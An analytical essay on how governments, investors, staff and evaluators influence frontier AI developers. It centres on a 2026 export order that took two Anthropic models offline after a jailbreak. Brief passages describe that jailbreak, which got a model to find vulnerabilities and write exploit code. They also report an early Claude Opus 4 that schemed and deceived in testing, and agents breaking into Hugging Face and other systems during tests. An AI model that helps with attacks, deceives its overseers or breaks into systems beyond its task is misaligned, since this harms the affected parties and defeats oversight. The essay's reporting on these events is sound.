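Chip export rules affect AI developers indirectly, through their suppliers. A government can also give orders directly to developers in its own country. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted a frontier model that was already on sale, and within five hours Anthropic had taken its two strongest models offline. Anthropic's ownership of the weights, its founders' control of the company, and billions in investment from Amazon and Google did not keep the models available.

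### The legal tools

American export rules normally list the products that need a licence. The Commerce Department can also tell one company, in a private letter, that a particular product now needs one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a letter can stop a company's own foreign employees from using its product.

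The government is also a customer, so it can insist on terms in its contracts, or refuse to buy a product and forbid its contractors to use it in government work. Two laws let the Pentagon take both steps against a company it considers a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously kept for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Under the Defense Production Act, it might instead force a company to supply something essential to national security.

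Companies sometimes accept voluntary terms because they know the government could use one of these powers if they refused.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend software.

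Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

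Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

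In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards to test before release, as well as staff and compute for joint research.

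Some of this would have happened anyway, because Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The change to Fable 5 is easier to attribute to the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so it presumably would not have made this change so quickly without the order. The government had influenced how a frontier model behaves, and no patent owner or chip maker is known to have done the same. If Anthropic is right about the technique, the change made Fable 5 less useful to defenders without hindering attackers much.

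### Why the government acted

Officials said they feared hostile users could access Fable 5's hacking abilities. They had spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

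Trust between the administration and Anthropic had been falling for weeks. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to give access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

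Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. Anthropic chose both the tests and the reviewer, but other researchers could easily check its claim about models sold to the public.

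Some people saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for advertising its model as dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Ball and Girnus.

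The earlier concerns about Mythos count against the idea that security was only a pretext. So does the government's decision to also hold back OpenAI's next model that month, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. But the government made a request to OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic 90 minutes and then issued an order.

A court might have struck down the order. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed these powers for models that people use over the internet. But a lawsuit would have helped Anthropic only if the court ruled quickly. Anthropic waited 17 days for a first ruling in its favour in its case against the Pentagon, and the June controls lasted 18 days.

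### What Amazon contributed

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon, and several other outlets also reported that Jassy spoke to officials. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

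The accounts differ more on how much the call mattered. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials on 11 and 12 June. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, though he wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. The National Security Agency was already asking for controls, so the order might have come without Amazon's involvement, perhaps later.

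Amazon's influence here probably did not come from its stake in Anthropic. The shares carry no votes, and they gave Jassy a reason to keep quiet, since the order endangered an investment of at least $13 billion. The stake might, however, have made his warning more believable, because Amazon stood to lose money from it.

Without the technical finding, Jassy would have had only a general worry to report. But Anthropic had the same finding and kept Fable 5 on sale. The model came off sale about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, who could get the government to act. Jassy's access to officials therefore seems to have decided the outcome. A lone researcher with the same jailbreak would probably have reported it to Anthropic and heard nothing further.

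It isn't clear that Amazon got what it wanted. Jassy may not have expected export controls, and Amazon's own customers lost access to both models. Afterwards Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined Anthropic in drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The criteria are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. If officials adopt the scale, the companies that wrote it will have helped decide when a government steps in.

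### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

Anthropic was trying to limit the government's use of Claude at the same time as the government was restricting what the company could sell. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

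In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

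On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The first threat would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the second as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

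Because the Pentagon relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair process and gone beyond what the law allowed. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

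The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the two courts differed. The law in Lin's case required a bad motive, but the Washington majority held that the law in their case did not. They considered it enough that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. They cited its refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case required malice too.

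Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that "the government only had to win once", so contractors still risk breaking the rules if they use Claude in Pentagon work. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

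Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, because a commander can't easily plan around software whose maker may object halfway through an operation. That is a good reason to buy from another company, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude for work that had nothing to do with the military.

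Anthropic's terms barred Claude, at least on paper, from two kinds of work, but there is no sign that they kept the military from doing that work, because it could get models elsewhere. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Replacing Claude took time. The Pentagon still used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

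The government didn't get its way either. Its two-year contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, or about $100 million a year. That was about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate, which had reached $47 billion by May. Anthropic puts its total losses from the blacklisting in the billions, because contractors and other customers left too, but Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's announcement.

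The June order worked much faster because it affected customers everywhere. The government buys a tiny part of what Anthropic sells, but its export powers can stop Anthropic from selling a model at all.

### Requests and voluntary commitments

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have made this compulsory without authority from Congress.

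On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite optimal. The government issued no order, but its pressure delayed the wider release by weeks, until July.

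A developer might agree to a short delay to avoid risking a ban. Suppose the delay would mean a loss of 5 and a ban a loss of 100. If the developer thinks refusing carries a 10% risk of a ban, its expected loss from refusing is 10, so it accepts the delay. The request can work even if the government's legal position is weak, as long as the developer isn't sure of winning quickly. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary path.

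The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what a developer has to do to pass.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is less demanding. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that developers should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. Developers should also make sure their models don't break into other systems, which several companies' models had recently done during tests. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the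 auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord could affect how developers check their models only if those standards or the auditors require something the companies weren't already doing. Altman and Amodei had both called for government guardrails, so the accord may require less of them than they were willing to accept.

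### Whether such orders are too rare and costly to matter

These powers arguably matter less than the June shutdown suggests. The Commerce Department had never used export controls this way. It withdrew the order in under three weeks, and OpenAI's customers waited only a little longer for GPT-5.6. The order also hurt the government's aims, because it took a defensive tool away from American and allied organisations and delayed American developers while the administration was trying to stay ahead of China. The blacklisting has drawbacks too. In a court filing, 17 former national security officials pointed out that the Pentagon remains interested in Mythos, and warned that developers will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for it (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

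The government withdrew the June order only after Anthropic had accepted its conditions, and the blacklisting is still partly in force after nine months. The small number of orders is weak evidence about the government's power, because a government rarely has to carry out threats that work. OpenAI's compliance two weeks after the shutdown is better evidence.

These drawbacks do limit what the government can ask for. It loses almost nothing by asking for early access or an extra safeguard. Keeping the best American model off the market for a year would be much harder to sustain, especially when, in Anthropic's tests, a Chinese open-weight model could do what had caused the alarm. Foreign customers also have a reason to look elsewhere. After the shutdown, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over these models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

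## Technical expertise compared with ownership

The June order against Anthropic started with a flaw that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. Finding it took technical expertise, which can give people influence over AI even if they own none of its inputs. In frontier AI, expertise means knowing how to train a strong model, and how to test a model and judge how capable or dangerous it is. A developer owns what its experts produce, but the experts can leave.

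### What experts know that nobody has written down

Part of this expertise is in published papers. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people have but can't fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. The design was public, but every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

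Training a large model takes knowledge that engineers gain from experience. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of the team that trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Sometimes the model's errors shot up, and the team had to decide whether to wait or to go back to a saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights. A published recipe gives the final settings but doesn't teach engineers which warning signs they can ignore.

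Testing a model takes judgement too. A tester who phrases tasks badly or gives the model poor tools may conclude that it lacks an ability it has.

An engineer has to join a company with 100,000 chips to learn how to keep that many working together in a training run. Expertise in the largest training runs therefore depends partly on ownership, although the owner loses an engineer's expertise when the engineer resigns. Testing needs much less compute, so small outside groups can be good at it if a developer gives them access to its models.

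### Whether experts have leverage

Developers need expertise, the first of the five conditions for leverage. Amazon and Meta own vast amounts of compute, but neither makes one of the strongest models.

Whether a developer can replace departing staff in time depends on how many leave. A large lab can replace one researcher, but replacing most of a team takes far longer because the newcomers have to learn the lab's own systems and the people who could teach them have left.

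Experts can always withhold their work, since no court will force an employee to stay, and in California most can go straight to a competitor. But the developer keeps the weights, code and data and can go on selling its current model, so a walkout mainly threatens the next one.

Famous researchers can easily bear the losses from leaving an employer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired an engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. Junior staff and people whose work visas depend on their employer have more to lose.

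Employees can check a developer's conduct better than any supplier can, because they see the training runs and test results. But they have difficulty acting together. Suppose a safety measure would cost the developer 50 times as much as losing one researcher. A threat to leave would then work only if more than 50 researchers made it, and each of them may prefer to let colleagues take the risk.

### OpenAI in November 2023

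In November 2023, three groups had different kinds of power over OpenAI. The board of its nonprofit parent had formal control, Microsoft supplied the money and compute, and the staff knew how to build the models.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They didn't need anyone else's consent, because investors had no vote. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

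Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

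OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff work for his successor. It reportedly asked Dario Amodei to take over and merge the company with Anthropic, which would have given it another expert team, but he declined.

Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models and could have slowed its payments and supply of compute, but it could not reinstate Altman. Without the people who had built the models, its licence would have covered technology that was going out of date.

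The employees had no votes, model weights or chips. If they had resigned without another employer, they would have had to raise money and find compute during a severe chip shortage. Microsoft solved that problem by offering all of them jobs. If they had accepted, the board would have been left with legal control of a company with almost no employees. The outcome probably required both the staff's skill and Microsoft's money.

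The letter is weaker evidence of what the staff would have done. Employees gave up nothing by signing, and colleagues pressured one another. They also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered an upcoming sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The staff changed who ran OpenAI, but its largest investor wanted the same change, so the episode is weak evidence of whether employees could impose a safety measure that investors opposed. The old board did get a few concessions. Altman temporarily gave up his board seat and accepted an outside investigation, which found in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board.

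### Building good models with fewer chips

Technical experts would have more power if their skill could replace compute, and DeepSeek seemed to show that it could. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3 and reported that the final training run had used about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. V3 did about as well on many tests as Meta's largest model of 2024, which had taken about 31 million chip-hours on better chips.

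DeepSeek's engineers used their expertise to make up for restricted hardware. To save compute, they split the network into parts and used only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and they stored many numbers with less precision. To work around the slow connections between their H800 chips, they wrote low-level code that set aside part of each chip for managing communication.

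The $5.6 million covered only the final run, as DeepSeek stated in its paper. It excluded salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, and DeepSeek calculated the cost of the chips as if it had rented them. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, a figure that excluded the base model and the research.

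Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months old, at a cost not far below the normal trend. He estimated that costs usually fall about fourfold a year, which would make the same ability about 2.5 times cheaper after eight months. He runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, but his analysis is sounder than comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with an American company's whole budget. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

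Moonshot's costs are even less certain. In November 2025 CNBC reported, citing one source, that training Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million. Moonshot replied that the figure was not official and the cost was hard to calculate because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

Each company made one training run several times cheaper than outsiders expected, but used far more compute than that run needed to work out how. They may also have saved work by training on American models' answers. Moonshot expects much longer gaps between major releases if it loses the compute it rents abroad, which suggests that skill can't fully replace chips.

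### Measuring the trade-off between researchers and compute

Economists measure how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for AI research. In their model, a lab's research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L:

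F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number γ sets the weight of compute. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can compensate with more or better researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of chips to test their ideas on.

Suppose γ is one half and a lab gets ten times as much labour with the same compute. With σ = 2.58, research effort rises 4.6-fold. With σ = 0.5, it rises only 1.8-fold, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. With σ = 0, it doesn't rise at all.

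Nobody can observe F, so Whitfill and Wu worked from what labs bought. A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its compute K and its human staff H so that

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2.58, the lab buys about six times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, it changes nothing. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The result was σ = 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes.

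Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a lab can afford, which is proportional to K divided by the compute T used for training. The equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + a constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and large experiments was σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two almost perfect complements.

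The answers differ because calculations became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves while the best models need four times as many, an experiment on a full-sized model costs twice as much. Labs bought much more compute per researcher as calculations got cheaper, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. They also kept paying for experiments whose price rose faster than wages, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

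The data are insufficient to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The left side of the equation therefore equals ln T − ln H, minus a constant. In the second version ln T is also on the right, so it accounts for nearly all the movement in compute by construction, and the estimate of σ depends on how headcount moved with prices. They acknowledge that they are essentially assuming a constant number of large experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models, so the one-third ratio may be wrong even for OpenAI.

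The first version is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. The paper is most useful for showing that the disagreement depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can learn enough, skill can replace a lot of compute, but if they have to test ideas at nearly full size, the owner of the chips keeps a strong position however good the researchers are.

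### What outside evaluators have changed

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models. The UK government's AI Security Institute does similar work but has no legal power to demand access to models.

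Evaluators' findings have led developers to change some safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic said that testers from the British institute and its American counterpart had found a new kind of universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any topic. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that method. OpenAI said the same year that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes in response.

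The effect on releases is harder to establish. Apollo Research, a London evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025, saying it had largely fixed the problem, which it had traced partly to training data left out by mistake. Anthropic might therefore have made the same correction without Apollo.

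Some developers have also withheld access. Leading companies promised in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute their next models.

METR's relationship with Anthropic shows how much access a persistent evaluator can get, even after a blunt review. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and vague questions. From August to October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on compute and headcount, and about 15 interviews with staff.

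Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic used that right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that there were redactions and whether its conclusions relied on the redacted material. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

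Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and read the models' reasoning for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, and each company approved what non-public evidence METR could use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legislature could demand evidence that companies withhold, but METR can only ask for it.

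In November METR may also have affected a formal decision. Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. McCandlish had already announced that Anthropic would publish its own assessment, so METR may only have brought the decision forward.

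### Staff protests and departures

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon's drone footage project and about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. A 2026 letter with more than 600 signatures failed to stop the classified Pentagon deal. The earlier protest was much larger and the contract much smaller, so giving in cost Google less. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quotes a source who describes a "constant battle" for those with moral objections, but other sources blame the low morale on being a step behind competitors.

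OpenAI staff got a contract changed but did not get the compute they asked for. In May 2024 Piper reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Within days OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from it. OpenAI gave up little by doing so, and keeping the clause would have hurt its reputation with potential recruits.

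OpenAI had also promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported the following May that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never gave it close to a fifth. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

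Later events did more than these resignations to move people into safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the work its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test.

Experts have had the largest effect by leaving to start new companies. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, have used their position to refuse Pentagon demands and to give METR access. But their skill would not have been enough without billions of dollars, mostly from companies that own compute.

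### Joint safety work and antitrust law

Experts at competing labs could also set common safety standards, so that a careful lab would not lose business to a careless one. Felstead lists possible forms of cooperation, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing compute for safety research, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold.

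Some AI developers already cooperate with competitors. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members share information about risks under a voluntary agreement. Few details of how they share it are public.

An agreement to pause is legally much riskier. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement to produce less as illegal, whatever its motives. A joint pause could look like such an agreement. Sharing test results is easier to defend, unless the labs also reveal release dates or prices. In 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on acceptable cooperation between competitors.

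Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed. Felstead thinks the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from cooperating even if their fears are exaggerated, and proposes legal protection modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Labs might also refuse to cooperate for commercial reasons and use antitrust law as an excuse. No court has ruled on a safety agreement between frontier labs.

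The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Anthropic's researchers can't slow the whole industry by themselves, and an agreement among the leading labs to do so would be the kind that most worries antitrust lawyers.

### When AI does more of the research

Experts' leverage depends on how much developers need them. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where each generation of AI speeds up development of the next. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own figure from September.

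METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate rests partly on benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as it got more data.

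*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which many research tasks lack.

A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant overall speed-up. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to correct or steer about 88% of code changes. An internal index built on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google attributed Argon's above-trend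 score to more compute and investment.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Google's index was rising about 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the low end of METR's range, and a few months of data aren't enough to distinguish that from no change. METR had a year of data and studied a company whose models are especially good at programming. Google's account has also changed. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu said in late November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models. An interview is a better place to advertise progress than a safety report, but Google had also released more models by then.

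The cause of Anthropic's speed-up matters more for the balance between people and owners. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR attributed too much of the speed-up to AI. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips that run experiments. If AI tools double the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. The lab then has a strong reason to buy more compute to test the extra ideas, and if it doubles compute too, progress doubles. On this view, AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration and chip suppliers for a large part of the rest.

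Other economists also expect shortages elsewhere to limit what AI labour can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running AI researchers. The last of these is new. Human researchers need chips only for their experiments, whereas an AI researcher needs chips to think. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the labour available to a lab is

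L = H + A × K_inf ÷ c

where H is the human staff, A the quality of the algorithms, K_inf the compute for running AI researchers, and c the compute that one of them needs. A lab can then get more research labour by renting more chips.

A walkout has less effect when AI does much of a lab's research. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 700 of them leave. Without AI, it loses 70% of its research labour. If AI does the work of another 4,000 people, it loses 14%. AI systems also don't sign open letters or take their skills to a competitor.

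The calculation assumes that AI can do everything the departing people did, which isn't yet true. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for running models. At Google, people still choose research directions, design experiments and work out what has gone wrong in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so progress depends on the tasks that only people can do until AI takes those over. Until then, the few people who can do those tasks would be harder to replace than before, while other staff would be easier to replace.

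OpenAI's researchers seem to see their agents as closer substitutes for colleagues than for chips. When the company asked what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In October, the median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

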